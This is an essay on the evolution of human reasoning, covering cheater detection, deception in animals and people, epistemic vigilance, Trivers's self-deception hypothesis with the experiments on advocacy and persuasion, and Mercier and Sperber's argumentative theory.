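In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (2022), Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues found support for both the dietary and the social explanations of primate brain size. They studied 128 species with a method that allows for the time a species takes to adapt to a new way of life. Diet, mating system and group size together explained 31 per cent of the variation that remained after accounting for body size. More complex social systems were associated with larger brains, and leaf-eating with smaller ones. Group size had a slight effect, but it was the opposite of what the social explanation predicts. Doubling group size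 was associated with a brain 2.7 per cent smaller over the 73 million years of the primate family tree.

Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reviewed 44 studies and traced much of the disagreement to how researchers measured brains. Social measures correlated with the relative size of the neocortex in all six studies that used it, but with brain size relative to body size in only seven of fifteen. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that the studies finding no link with group size tested constraints on brain size rather than selection for it. On this view, a diet rich in fruit explains how a species can sustain a large brain but not why it needs one.

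That distinction is fair, but it does not show that social life came first. Animals might have become clever by foraging and then found large groups easier to manage. Even if we knew which came first, we would learn little about whether reasoning is reliable, because measuring a baboon's neocortex does not show whether the baboon's conclusions are true.

### Catching cheats

In *The logic of social exchange* (1989), the psychologist Leda Cosmides tested how people draw inferences about exchange, in which each person gives something up to get something in return. Someone who takes the benefit without giving anything up does well unless others notice. Cosmides argued that selection had therefore given people special procedures for reasoning about exchange, including one for finding cheats, and she looked for them with Wason's card puzzle.

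On most rules of the form "if this, then that", 25 per cent of people or fewer choose the right cards, according to the UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology's *Reasoning about Social Exchange*. When the rule describes an exchange and breaking it amounts to cheating, 65 to 85 per cent choose correctly.

Cosmides attributed this result to people looking for cheats, rather than to their reasoning logically once a problem interests them. Suppose a market has the rule "If you take a mango, you leave a shell." Anyone looking for violations should check the people who took a mango and the people who left no shell, who are also the people who might have cheated. If the rule is reversed to "If you leave a shell, you take a mango," the people to check are logically those who left a shell and those who took no mango. Someone looking for cheats would still check the same people as before, and would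 get the puzzle wrong. When Cosmides used reversed rules of this kind, most participants chose the cards that would expose a cheat. If she was right about the reason, people succeeded with the ordinary version partly because the logical answer happened to match the one that exposes cheats.

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance theory explains the selection task*, proposed instead that participants' choices depend on how they understand the rule before testing it. Participants infer the consequences that come to mind most easily, stop when the rule seems relevant enough, and choose the cards that bear on those consequences. Given the rule that every card with an A has a 2, they think of cards with an A and a 2, so they turn over the A and the 2. Given a rule about beer and the drinking age, they think of an under-age drinker, so they check the beer and the young customer. On this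 account, cheating is only one way to bring to mind a case that would break the rule. A story about a faulty machine that had been printing As without 2s should also help.

Girotto, Kemmelmeier and colleagues (2001) supported this in *Inept reasoners or pragmatic virtuosos?* by showing that the same rule could draw either the usual wrong choice or the right one, depending on how they presented it. Sperber and Girotto concluded in *Use or misuse of the selection task?* that people's understanding of the rule tends to determine which cards they choose before any special ability for reasoning about exchange could come into play. The UCSB Center for Evolutionary Psychology replies that cheating has an effect of its own. It argues that if every rule about what is permitted brought the offender to mind, people would be equally accurate with all such rules, but they are not.

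Researchers still disagree about why some participants succeed on these problems. One side thinks they were looking for cheats, and the other thinks they understood a sentence in context. Neither side thinks they worked out the logical form of the rule, so high scores are poor evidence that social selection produced a general grasp of logic.

### What a liar has to get right

A more direct argument is that deceivers need to know the truth to succeed. Suppose a forager who wants to keep a rival away from a fruit tree falsely reports a leopard by the stream on the way to it.

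To keep a rival away from the fruit tree by lying about a leopard, the forager has to know which path leads to the tree. The forager also has to know what the rival believes, because a rival who has just come from the stream will not be fooled, and one who knows about the fruit may guess the motive. The rival's reaction matters too. A timid rival will stay at home, but a bold one may fetch friends with spears, who will walk past the tree. Finally, the forager has to be able to answer questions, such as where the tracks are and why the children were allowed to fetch water this morning.

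Liars need the truth about many subjects, but about some much more than others. A forager who lies about a tree still has to be right about it in order to eat from it. But someone can win an argument by reporting the wishes of the spirits without having any true beliefs about spirits.

*Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* notes that an animal can practise tactical deception without knowing that it is causing a false belief. It may rely on what it has learned about how others respond in various circumstances, or on what it would do in their place. The chimpanzee that got rid of its grin, for example, need only have learned that rivals attack opponents who show one.

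To predict the victim's conclusion, a liar has to predict the inferences the victim will actually make, including the bad ones, so knowing which arguments are valid isn't enough. Suppose people in the camp tend to reason that leopards scratch bark and this bark is scratched, so a leopard has been here. The inference is invalid, since bears and knives scratch bark too. Suppose also that 70 rivals in 100 would fall for it, while only 40 in 100 would follow a longer, valid argument from some other false report. A liar who assumed that people accept only valid arguments would choose the valid one and fail 60 times in 100. A liar who knew how people in the camp reason would scratch a tree with a knife instead, and fail only 30 times in 100.

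Selection for deceit favours true beliefs about how other people think. The liar may have learned by careful observation, for example, that the rival will take the scratches for a leopard's. But such selection need not free the liar from the same fallacy. The easiest way to predict someone's conclusion is to imagine seeing the evidence and notice what conclusion comes to mind, which works well if the liar and the victim make the same mistakes. A liar who had outgrown the fallacy would have to give up this method and learn, case by case, where everyone else goes wrong.

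Liars start to benefit from valid arguments when their victims insist on them. If rivals who accepted scratched bark as evidence went hungry often enough, they would learn to ask what else could have scratched it, and the liar would need a better argument. The argument that deceivers need the truth therefore holds for the facts they act on and for the minds of their victims, but their inferences need only be good enough to convince their listeners.

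### Signals as manipulation

In 1978 Richard Dawkins and John Krebs argued that the main function of animal signals is to manipulate others. In their view, an animal signals because this gets another animal to do something that benefits the signaller, whether or not the signal is accurate. For example, a harmless snake benefits from having the colours of a venomous one because predators avoid it.

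In *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, Sperber (2001) contrasts Krebs and Dawkins's original position with that of the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who believed that God had given people a propensity to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe others. Sperber considers both positions too extreme. Krebs and Dawkins had in effect conceded this in 1984, when they revised their position to take account of the receiver's interests. They added what they called mind-reading, in which one animal predicts what another will do from its behaviour. A dog bares its teeth when it is about to bite, and animals that notice this can escape. Dogs can then scare others off by baring their teeth with no intention of biting, which eventually makes it useful for the others to distinguish real threats from empty ones.

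Receivers therefore limit how much deceit there can be, in animals as in people. *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche* (Moser, Buckner and colleagues, 2023) cites Dawkins and Krebs for the point that deception is rarer in nature than honest communication. Communication can persist even when the two parties want different things, as long as both gain on average over the long run, so a good deal of lying is still possible.

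### Truthful speakers and trusting listeners

Sperber applied this reasoning to people. He assumed that perception and private inference are mostly reliable. Honeybees can pass on what they learn almost unchanged, so a bee that follows another's dance ends up knowing where the food is much as if it had found the food itself. When Mary tells John that there is beer in the refrigerator, however, John first has to understand what she means and can then decide whether to believe her.

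Sperber set out the possible results of a single message in a table.

| | Listener trusts | Listener distrusts |
|---|---|---|
| **Speaker is truthful** | Speaker gains, listener gains | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |
| **Speaker is untruthful** | Speaker gains, listener loses | Speaker loses, listener gains nothing |

The speaker's result depends only on whether the listener trusts the message. A speaker whom nobody believes has wasted the effort, even if the message was true. The listener's result also depends on whether the speaker is truthful, because trusting a truthful speaker helps the listener and trusting an untruthful one does harm.

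Sperber concludes that the game has no stable solution, but the table alone does not quite prove this. If the speaker is truthful and the listener trusts, neither can do better by changing, so game theorists would call the pair an equilibrium. It is a weak one, because the speaker would do just as well by lying. Sperber adds that speakers choose a message for its effect on the listener, rather than choosing between truth and falsehood as such. The most useful message is often true, but when it is false, the payoffs in the table give the speaker no reason to be honest.

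In an invented example, a listener gains 2 by believing a true message and loses 8 by believing a false one. Trusting everyone is then worthwhile only if more than 80 per cent of messages are true. If 90 per cent are true, the listener gains an average of 1 per message. But listeners who believe everything make lying easy, and if the share of true messages falls to 70 per cent, the listener loses an average of 1 per message and would do better to believe nobody. Since a listener who believes nobody misses all the true messages, listeners who can tell when to trust have an advantage.

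Sperber thinks that repeated contact between people only partly solves the problem of dishonest speakers. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game where each player is tempted to cheat but both do better if neither does, players can keep each other honest by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has just cheated. Listeners could similarly stop believing anyone who lies, but a lie is weak evidence about the speaker's next message, because someone who lied about one thing has no particular reason to lie about another. Listeners also can't simply switch to another speaker, as shoppers can switch shops after being cheated, because every speaker knows things that nobody else does, if only about themselves.

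People therefore go on believing spouses, colleagues and politicians whom they have caught lying. A good reputation does not always require honesty, because some lies are more believable than some truths, and a powerful person may value a flatterer's loyalty more than accuracy.

Listeners can at best adjust their trust to the speaker, the situation and the topic, and some deceit will still succeed. Sperber concludes that "a significant proportion of socially acquired beliefs are likely to be false", even when communication works as it evolved to, but he does not estimate the proportion.

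### An arms race over arguments

Speakers can also persuade people who don't trust them. Sperber points out that a notorious liar could still convince people of a mathematical truth with a clear proof. His explanation of how people came to argue begins with the listener's need to decide what to believe.

A listener can watch for signs of insincerity, but liars can partly fake sincerity, and speakers who have come to believe their own lies don't need to. A listener can also trust friends more than strangers. Sperber was most interested in coherence checking, which works because a liar has to fit the story to everything the audience knows, and each added detail is another chance of contradiction. If a lie has a 90 per cent chance of fitting any one fact the listener knows, its chance of fitting ten independent facts is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

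Sperber proposes that coherence checking evolved as a defence against other people's lies. It would also catch a person's own mistakes, but he argues that this benefit alone would not justify the effort. Someone with 1,000 beliefs would have to make 499,500 comparisons just to check them in pairs, and the checking could itself go wrong. Perception and private inference are dependable enough not to need such checking, but other people may want the listener to be mistaken. Sperber would therefore be surprised to find coherence checking in any other species.

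This seems the weakest step in his account. A hunter who remembers that the herd went north, and then finds fresh tracks heading south, has good reason to notice the conflict even though nobody has lied. Checking takes effort, which is a reason not to compare every belief with every other, but it doesn't justify ignoring a conflict between two beliefs about where to find food.

If listeners looked for coherence, speakers could in turn persuade them by displaying it. Instead of just saying that there was a leopard by the stream, the forager could say that the monkeys there are giving a certain call, and that they give it only when they see a leopard. To lay out a case like this, a speaker needs words such as "if", "or" and "unless", and others such as "therefore", "since" and "nevertheless". Sperber suggests that this vocabulary developed for persuasion rather than as an aid to thought, as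 most people assume. He offers no evidence from the history of languages and claims only that his idea may be easier to defend.

Once speakers were displaying their reasons, listeners benefited from examining them, which gave speakers an incentive to find reasons that would stand up to examination. Everyone both speaks and listens, so the same people acquired both skills. According to Sperber, the result was a specialised ability to judge reasons. He and Mercier later built the argumentative theory around this ability.

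Bad arguments survive this process. Speakers usually leave out some of their premises, and listeners have to check the rest while still working out what the speaker means. Checking every argument thoroughly would take more effort than it was worth, so a speaker's argument only has to withstand as much checking as the audience is likely to do. Philosophers since Plato have regarded sophistry, the use of clever but misleading arguments, as a corruption of argument. Sperber holds that it "contributes to making argumentation adaptive", because speakers gain more from a practice that also works when their claims are false.

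The amount of sophistry should depend on how many listeners check arguments. Suppose a speaker can support a claim with a sound argument, which convinces 60 per cent of listeners, or with a sophism, which convinces 80 per cent of those who don't check it and 10 per cent of those who do. If a fraction *r* of listeners check, the sophism convinces 0.8 − 0.7*r* of them, so it is the better choice as long as *r* is below about 29 per cent. Above that level, even a speaker who doesn't care about the truth should use the sound argument. But once most speakers do so, listeners gain little by checking, so fewer of them check and sophisms become the better choice again. Honest and dishonest argument can then persist together for much the same reason as cooperators and deceivers in McNally and Jackson's model. When the claim is false, the speaker may have no sound argument to use, in which case more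 checking makes the speaker less persuasive but no more truthful.

Sperber adds that liars have to present themselves as truthful and sophists as rational, or nobody would listen to them. So everyone in a conversation openly accepts standards of truth and rationality, which serve the listener. Accepting them constrains a speaker only if listeners notice when an argument falls short. Yet most people get ordinary rules in the card puzzle wrong, even with plenty of time and nobody trying to mislead them.

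## Self-deception as an aid to deceiving others

Sperber mentioned that speakers who believe their own lies have no insincerity to hide. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers had drawn a broader conclusion from this idea in 1976, in the foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. Trivers argued that if animals deceive one another, selection will favour those that can spot deception. It should then also favour some self-deception, because deceivers cannot give away facts and motives they are unaware of. He therefore called the idea that selection favours ever more accurate pictures of the world "a very naive view of mental evolution".

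Trivers later added that a solitary animal seems to have nothing to gain by misrepresenting the world to itself. Self-deception helps an animal deceive others that watch for signs of what it knows. Suppose the forager who invented a leopard by the stream comes to believe in it. The forager's voice no longer wavers and the rival stays away from the fruit tree, but the forager goes thirsty to avoid the stream. Trivers's hypothesis requires the gain in persuasion to outweigh such losses.

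### The advantages of believing a lie

In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011), the psychologist William von Hippel and Trivers described three advantages a self-deceiver has over a liar. A liar may look nervous, or look like someone trying to hide it, while a sincere speaker has nothing to suppress. Lying also takes mental effort, because the liar has to keep track of both the true version and the false one. Finally, if people discover the falsehood, they punish an honest mistake less than a lie. But a liar can also claim to have made an honest mistake, so the self-deceiver gains this last advantage only if the claim sounds more convincing from someone who means it.

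Von Hippel and Trivers also extended the idea from particular lies to people's general opinion of themselves. Someone who overrates their own strength or talent can show more confidence than the facts justify, and a rival may back down without testing that confidence.

Von Hippel and Trivers argue that the same person can be both deceiver and deceived because mental processes can be partly separate. Someone's unconscious memory or attitude may differ from their conscious one, or their automatic reactions may contradict their considered opinion. For example, a man who sincerely says he has forgiven his brother may still avoid sitting next to him.

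The psychologist Robert Kurzban made a similar proposal in *Why Everyone (Else) Is a Hypocrite* (2010), comparing the conscious mind to a government's press secretary. A press secretary explains policy but does not make it, and is sometimes better off not knowing an awkward fact, because they can then deny it sincerely. In Kurzban's view, the mind consists of many specialised parts, and the part that talks to other people can be wrong while other parts keep accurate information and use it to guide behaviour.

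If Kurzban is right that part of the mind works like a government's press secretary, that part can be ignorant while the rest of the mind works well. People may still avoid tigers and find water perfectly well. But reasoning, unlike most inference, looks very much like the press secretary's job, so the arguments people produce would be unreliable.

### How well do listeners detect lies?

The most obvious objection is that people are bad at detecting lies, so liars have little reason to deceive themselves. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges and found that the judges distinguished lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They believed 61 per cent of the true statements and 53 per cent of the lies.

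If a self-deceiver comes across exactly like a truthful speaker, self-deception raises the chance of persuading such a judge by only 8 percentage points. If persuading the judge is worth 10 units to the speaker, self-deception gains the speaker 0.8 units on average. Selection will not favour it if the false belief loses the speaker more than that in other decisions.

Von Hippel and Trivers reply that most of these experiments made detection unusually hard, because the judges watched strangers who had little to lose and could not question them. Mann, Vrij and Bull (2004) provide some support for this. They showed 99 British police officers videotaped interviews with real suspects, and the officers recognised about 64 per cent of the truths and 66 per cent of the lies, which means they believed the other 34 per cent of the lies. With this difference of 30 points between truths and lies believed,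 sincerity is worth 3 units rather than 0.8.

Other findings give the reply less support. DePaulo and colleagues (2003) reviewed 158 possible signs of lying and found that many had little or no connection with lying. Questioning the speaker doesn't necessarily help either. It tends to make listeners more trusting but no more accurate, which Levine and McCornack (2001) discuss as the "probing effect". Given the objection, the advantage of self-deception is probably smaller but still real. Our ancestors mostly lied to people who knew them well, and few experiments test that situation.

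### Checking the speaker and checking the claim

People who know each other well can also check a claim without studying the speaker's face. If someone says there are animals near a stream, for example, they can go there and look for tracks. This catches a self-deceiver as easily as a liar, so believing a false claim doesn't help the speaker avoid detection, as it might if listeners were relying on the speaker's face.

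Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *If we can't lie to others, we will lie to ourselves* (2016) that a strong desire to look good, combined with a limited ability to lie, can explain many apparent cognitive biases. He concludes that conscious beliefs do not seem to be mostly "optimized to track reality". The title implies a trade-off, since people who get better at catching liars may cause each other to deceive themselves more.

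We can use the police officers' figures to work out when this happens. Suppose again that persuading the listener is worth 10 units, and that someone who holds a false belief loses 2 units in other decisions. On average, a liar gains 3.4 units, while a self-deceiver gains 6.4 and loses 2, which leaves 4.4, so self-deception is better. Now suppose that listeners also check the facts and so reject half of the false claims they would otherwise have believed. The liar's gain falls to 1.7. The self-deceiver gains 3.2 and still loses 2, which leaves 1.2, so lying is now better.

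Listeners who judge a speaker's sincerity, for example by tone of voice, give the speaker an incentive to believe falsehoods, which can make the speaker's own beliefs less accurate. Checking the claim itself reduces that incentive, so vigilant listeners may keep reasoning reliable when they check arguments and facts.

### Does a persuader need a false belief?

The psychologist David Dunning suggested in *Get thee to a laboratory* (2011) that a persuader could get the benefits of self-deception more easily. People may deceive better, he wrote, "by not caring about the truth". A man selling a used car who has never looked under the bonnet can say that it runs beautifully without hiding anything he knows or first convincing himself that it does.

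Self-deception and indifference to the truth are hard to tell apart from the outside, but they damage inference differently. If a seller who doesn't care whether a car's engine is sound needs the car himself, he can open the bonnet and find out, but one who has convinced himself that the engine is sound sees no reason to look.

Pinker (2011), in *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, raised the more general problem that a false belief distorts every other decision that relies on it. Drivers who worry about running out of fuel could set the gauge to read low, but they would also miscalculate how far a tank takes them. They would do better to keep the gauge accurate and refuel when it reads a quarter full. The animal at the waterhole needs an accurate estimate of danger for the same reason.

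This is a strong objection to the idea that people are overconfident because confidence gives them the courage to act, since a bolder rule would have the same effect without a false belief. It is a weaker objection to Trivers's hypothesis. Liars would have to know the truth but behave exactly as if they didn't, and if they could do that perfectly, nobody would ever catch them by their behaviour.

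In Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, Mercier argues that overconfidence may backfire in the long run, and that the term "self-deception" is misleading because no part of a person deliberately fools another part that is the self. The second objection is mostly about terminology. The first matters more, because people who hear someone boast for years can compare the boasts with the results.

### Confidence that pays

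Dunning also complained that the hypothesis needed laboratory tests more than indirect arguments. One difficulty with such tests is that participants who boast may not believe what they say. To address this, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, had participants bet on their own performance in an intellectual test, so anyone who knowingly exaggerated would lose money.

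After the test, half the participants learned that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well. These participants were more confident in their private bets than the others. They had not yet met anyone they needed to persuade, so the prospect of persuading was enough to raise their confidence.

Schwardmann and van der Weele then tested whether confidence itself persuades. They could not simply compare confident people with unconfident ones, because confident people may be more charming or may really have done better, so they gave participants feedback that was partly random. Suppose two people did equally well and each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of having come in the top half. Each receives a message that is right 75 per cent of the time. If one gets good news and the other bad news, their estimates should move to 75 and 25 per cent, a difference due only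 to luck. In the experiment, participants whose confidence had risen in this way were more persuasive when they met their listeners face to face.

This is good evidence that believing in oneself helps to persuade others. But the people with lucky feedback had a reason to be more confident, so they had not deceived themselves. The experiment also does not show how they would have compared with skilled actors. It supports both halves of Trivers's hypothesis, that people inflate their beliefs when they expect to persuade and that stronger beliefs persuade, but with different evidence for each.

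In a study by Soldà and colleagues (2020), participants who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their own performance. Some participants could also look for information about how they had done, and those who expected to persuade others searched in a way that brought them more positive feedback. The added confidence then made them more persuasive.

A similar pattern appears when people try to persuade others about somebody else. Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017), in *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, asked 306 people online to watch short videos of a man called Mark and then write about him, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to make Mark seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and others could give their honest impression. Some viewers saw Mark behave well at first, such as by returning a lost wallet, and badly later, such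 as by punching a friend. Others saw the bad behaviour first. Everyone could stop watching whenever they liked.

People who had to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if they saw the pleasant videos first. They then thought more highly of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. People who had to criticise him stopped sooner if they saw the unpleasant videos first. They then thought less of him, and their essays were also more convincing.

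### Debaters and lawyers

Debaters have more experience than laboratory participants of arguing for a side, and more reason to guard against its effects. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, studied experienced debaters at international competitions, where the organisers assign each team at random to argue for or against a topical motion. Because the assignment is random, any average difference in belief between the two sides must come from the assignment or from chance.

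Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that suited their side and became more confident in its position. The opposing sides' views had already diverged before the debate began, and neither an hour of exchanging arguments nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accurate answers removed the effect. The effects were smaller than in laboratory experiments. An earlier version of the study, *Self-Persuasion* (2019), also reported that debaters became more willing to donate to charities that matched their side. The abstract of the 2022 article no longer lists that result, so it is less secure than the change in factual beliefs.

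Lawyers have a professional reason to keep their beliefs separate from their arguments, since a lawyer who overrates a client's case may advise the client to reject a good settlement. In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) ran ten experiments with 3,104 participants and published their plans for six of the experiments in advance. Giving people an incentive to argue for one side was enough to change their beliefs about character, guilt and punishment, even when they could earn money by being accurate. Professional lawyers were affected too.

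The effect also appears quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists despite Intervention*, randomly assigned law students to one side of a legal argument and asked them to predict the outcome. Within 40 minutes, they substantially overestimated their own side's chances. Spamann reminded some of them that prediction requires a more neutral view than advocacy, but this made no difference.

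These experiments show clearly that arguing for a side changes what people believe, but they are weaker evidence that the change evolved because it helps people deceive. A debater preparing a case thinks of many reasons for one side and few for the other, and may then judge the question by the reasons that come to mind. The false confidence would then be a by-product of preparing an argument. Payments for accuracy can't rule this out, since people can't correct for reasons they never thought of. Experiments that also measure persuasion, such as the one Smith and colleagues ran with the essays about Mark, are better evidence for Trivers's explanation, although even a by-product can be useful.

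### Search, weighing and conclusion

Persuaders could go wrong in choosing what evidence to look for, in judging what it shows, or in drawing a conclusion it doesn't support. The essays about Mark seem to involve mainly the first mistake. Someone who has seen only the returned wallet is reasonable to think well of him. In that case the inference could still be conditionally reliable, even though the person's beliefs are often wrong.

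Biased searching does less harm than one might expect if the person weighs the evidence correctly. Suppose Mark is equally likely to be a good man, who behaves well in two thirds of his videos, or a bad man, who behaves well in one third. A viewer who wants to praise him stops after the first video if Mark behaves well in it, and otherwise watches a second. The viewer therefore sees Mark behave well once, badly and then well, or badly twice.

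| What the viewer sees | How often | Correct probability that Mark is good |
|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour, then stops | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bad behaviour, then good | 2/9 | 1/2 |
| Bad behaviour twice | 5/18 | 1/5 |

The average probability is (1/2 × 2/3) + (2/9 × 1/2) + (5/18 × 1/5) = 1/2, the same as the viewer's starting probability. Stopping early leaves the viewer with less information, but not with too favourable a view of Mark on average. That bias would require something else, such as misleading videos at the start, which the experimenters supplied, or giving bad news less weight than good news.

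People seem to weigh unwelcome evidence differently. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002) gave participants a version of Wason's card puzzle with a rule that implied they would die young. Because these participants wanted to reject the rule, they looked for the cards that could disprove it, and they chose correctly far more often than participants whose rule was not threatening. They evidently could test a rule properly, which people often don't do when they are content with the rule.

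An experiment on bargaining suggests that much of the harm happens while people take in the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) had pairs of participants negotiate the settlement of a lawsuit over a traffic accident, one as plaintiff and the other as defendant. When participants learned their roles before reading about the case, 28 per cent of pairs failed to settle. When they read about the case first, only 6 per cent failed. Both groups had the same documents and the same interests when they began to negotiate, so the main difference was whether they had read the documents knowing which side they were on.

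This result is fairly hopeful for inference itself, because it suggests that a role distorts what people notice and remember more than their ability to draw conclusions. But someone who has read a case file as a plaintiff can't easily reread it impartially.

### How far self-deception spreads

If self-deception evolved as an aid to persuasion, it should be strongest where persuasion matters most, such as in people's opinions of themselves and in quarrels between groups, and weak where other people's opinions don't matter. For example, a hunter may gain by believing he is the best archer in the camp, but not by believing a deer is closer than it is.

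The experiments on advocacy mostly measured beliefs close to the matter in dispute, so they cannot show whether arguing a case makes someone worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic. Still, there is some reason to expect bias to spread to neighbouring beliefs. The hunter who overrates his archery has to explain why he comes home with nothing. He may blame the arrows, then the man who made them, and then a rival's curse. Coherence checking, which Sperber describes as a defence against other people's lies, would here spread the hunter's self-deception, because the more carefully he kept his beliefs consistent, the more of them he would have to change.

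He could avoid this by keeping the flattering belief separate from the rest, as Kurzban's comparison suggests. He would boast about his archery but still creep closer to the deer than a good archer would need to. People probably do this to some extent. But the bets in Schwardmann and van der Weele's experiment rewarded accuracy, and participants who expected to persuade others still bet too confidently. If their minds also held a more accurate estimate, they didn't use it when their own money was at stake.

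Self-serving bias also distorts reasoning when there is nobody to persuade. Ditto and Lopez (1992) told participants that a strip of paper dipped in saliva would reveal whether they had an enzyme deficiency. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants told that an unchanged strip meant bad news waited longer for it to change than those told that it meant good news. Perhaps a habit that evolved for persuasion carries over to private questions. A simpler explanation is that people dislike bad news, and if so, not all self-deception is an aid to deceiving others.

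Self-deception is hard to allow for because people who are reliable on one subject may not be reliable on the next. *Errors, Lies, and Self-Deception*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, explains why by comparing lies with ordinary errors. If a possible spy has done ten jobs faithfully, that is only weak evidence about an unusually important eleventh, because a spy would save the betrayal for the job that mattered. On this view, people have accurate conscious beliefs in many situations and misleading ones in many others, so someone with excellent judgement about weather and footpaths might still be wrong about who deserves the larger share of the meat. The post suggests testing a possible spy without revealing which jobs are important. The negotiators who read the case before learning their roles were in a similar position, since they did not yet know which facts it would suit them to believe.

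## The argumentative theory, 2010 to 2017

In Sperber's 2001 account, speakers argue for whatever suits them and may have convinced themselves of it first, so if arguing leads people toward the truth, it is mostly because listeners reject bad arguments. Over the next decade, Sperber and his former student Mercier worked out how listeners might do this and built a general theory of reasoning on the answer.

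### Epistemic vigilance

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) compared conversation to walking down a crowded street. People don't worry about colliding with strangers, but they do watch where everyone is heading, and they watch more closely when somebody seems absent-minded or aggressive. They can trust one another largely because everyone is watching. Epistemic vigilance is therefore compatible with trust, though not with blind trust.

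A listener can check the speaker or the message. A reliable speaker has to know about the matter (competence) and be willing to share that knowledge (benevolence). Both vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good authority on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Working this out for every remark takes effort, so people often rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In a 2006 experiment by Willis and Todorov, people saw faces for a tenth of a second and rated how trustworthy they looked. These ratings agreed well with ratings made without a time limit (a correlation of 0.73), though this doesn't show that either set was accurate.

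Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred the word of a benevolent speaker to that of a malevolent one. Children did not understand until age four that a statement from someone described as a liar was false.

Listeners evaluate the message by coherence checking, which means testing whether it fits what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues point out that this need not take much extra effort, because listeners already bring some background beliefs to mind to understand a remark, and can check it against those. Suppose Andy believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy mentions that Gil is 22. Andy knows that medical training takes many years, so he must either doubt Lucy or stop believing that Gil is a doctor. But listeners will miss a falsehood if it conflicts only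 with beliefs that the remark does not bring to mind.

Some psychologists think listeners are much more credulous than this. In the early 1990s Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues had participants read supposed facts about the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". When participants were distracted from the word "false", they tended to remember the statement as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically believe what they hear and reject it only afterwards, if at all. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether a Monishna was a star. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) repeated the experiment with statements that it would matter more to know were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. This is a good reply, but it suggests people check very little when a subject doesn't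 concern them.

The philosopher Kourken Michaelian challenged the whole account in 2013. Sperber replied in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant. But speakers might instead be honest mainly because they share their listeners' aims, or because the truth is generally easier to manage than a lie, which Sperber and colleagues themselves allow. In that case, the fact that most testimony is true would be little evidence of how well listeners filter it.

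### What a suspicious listener loses

Listeners who believe too little miss useful information. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Andy and Barbara, who are gossiping about their friend Steve. Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she just says so, so she tells him that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy will take her word for the visits if he hasn't noticed them himself, and he can then judge whether they make a girlfriend likely without relying on her opinion.

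Reasons help both the speaker and the listener here. Take the listener from the earlier example, who gains 2 by believing a true message and loses 8 by believing a false one. If only 70 per cent of a speaker's claims are true, this listener does best to believe none of them, and both sides get nothing. Now suppose the speaker gives reasons, and the listener finds them convincing for 80 per cent of the true claims and 10 per cent of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, the listener accepts 56 true ones and 3 false ones, for an average gain of 0.88 per claim made, and the speaker persuades the listener 59 times instead of none.

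A much less discerning listener, who accepted 40 per cent of the false claims, would still gain 0.16 per claim on average, although about 18 per cent of the conclusions they accepted would be false. Argument can therefore benefit people who are rather poor judges of it, so the fact that it evolved is not evidence that people judge it well.

### Intuitions about reasons

By 2011 many psychologists divided thinking into quick intuition and slower, deliberate reasoning, and assumed that reasoning served mainly to correct intuition. Mercier and Sperber argued that reasoning itself depends on intuition. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Most people who consider this argument find it obvious that thinking is a good enough reason to believe that one exists, but they find it much harder to say why, and philosophers still disagree about it.

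Mercier and Sperber think every argument ultimately rests on intuitions of this kind, and that people are unaware of how they form these intuitions. People can deliberately link several steps into a longer argument, but they accept each step because it seems right. If so, reasoning can be only as reliable as these intuitions, and a long argument is more likely to contain a bad step than a short one. If a person's sense that one thing follows from another is right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten steps of a ten-step argument will be sound only about 60 per cent of the time.

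### What the theory predicts

Mercier and Sperber knew that critics dismiss many evolutionary hypotheses as "just so" stories. So they looked for features that reasoning should have if its main function is to produce and evaluate arguments, and said they would give up the hypothesis if reasoning turned out to fit some other function better.

Mercier and Sperber expected people to be skilled at real arguments, even those who do badly on abstract logic problems. For example, a slippery slope argument, which textbooks often list as a fallacy, is fairly good if the first step makes the later ones likely, and a skilled listener should notice whether it does. They admit that other theories also allow for this skill, but their own would be false if people lacked it.

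They also expected reasoning to work best in groups whose members disagree but want the right answer. Each member can look for arguments for one solution and leave the others to test them, which takes less work than having everyone examine every solution.

The theory's more distinctive prediction is that myside bias should appear when people produce arguments, but not when they evaluate other people's arguments to learn something. The bias should also lead people to support their own claims rather than confirm any claim they consider, so someone who dislikes a claim should be good at finding evidence against it.

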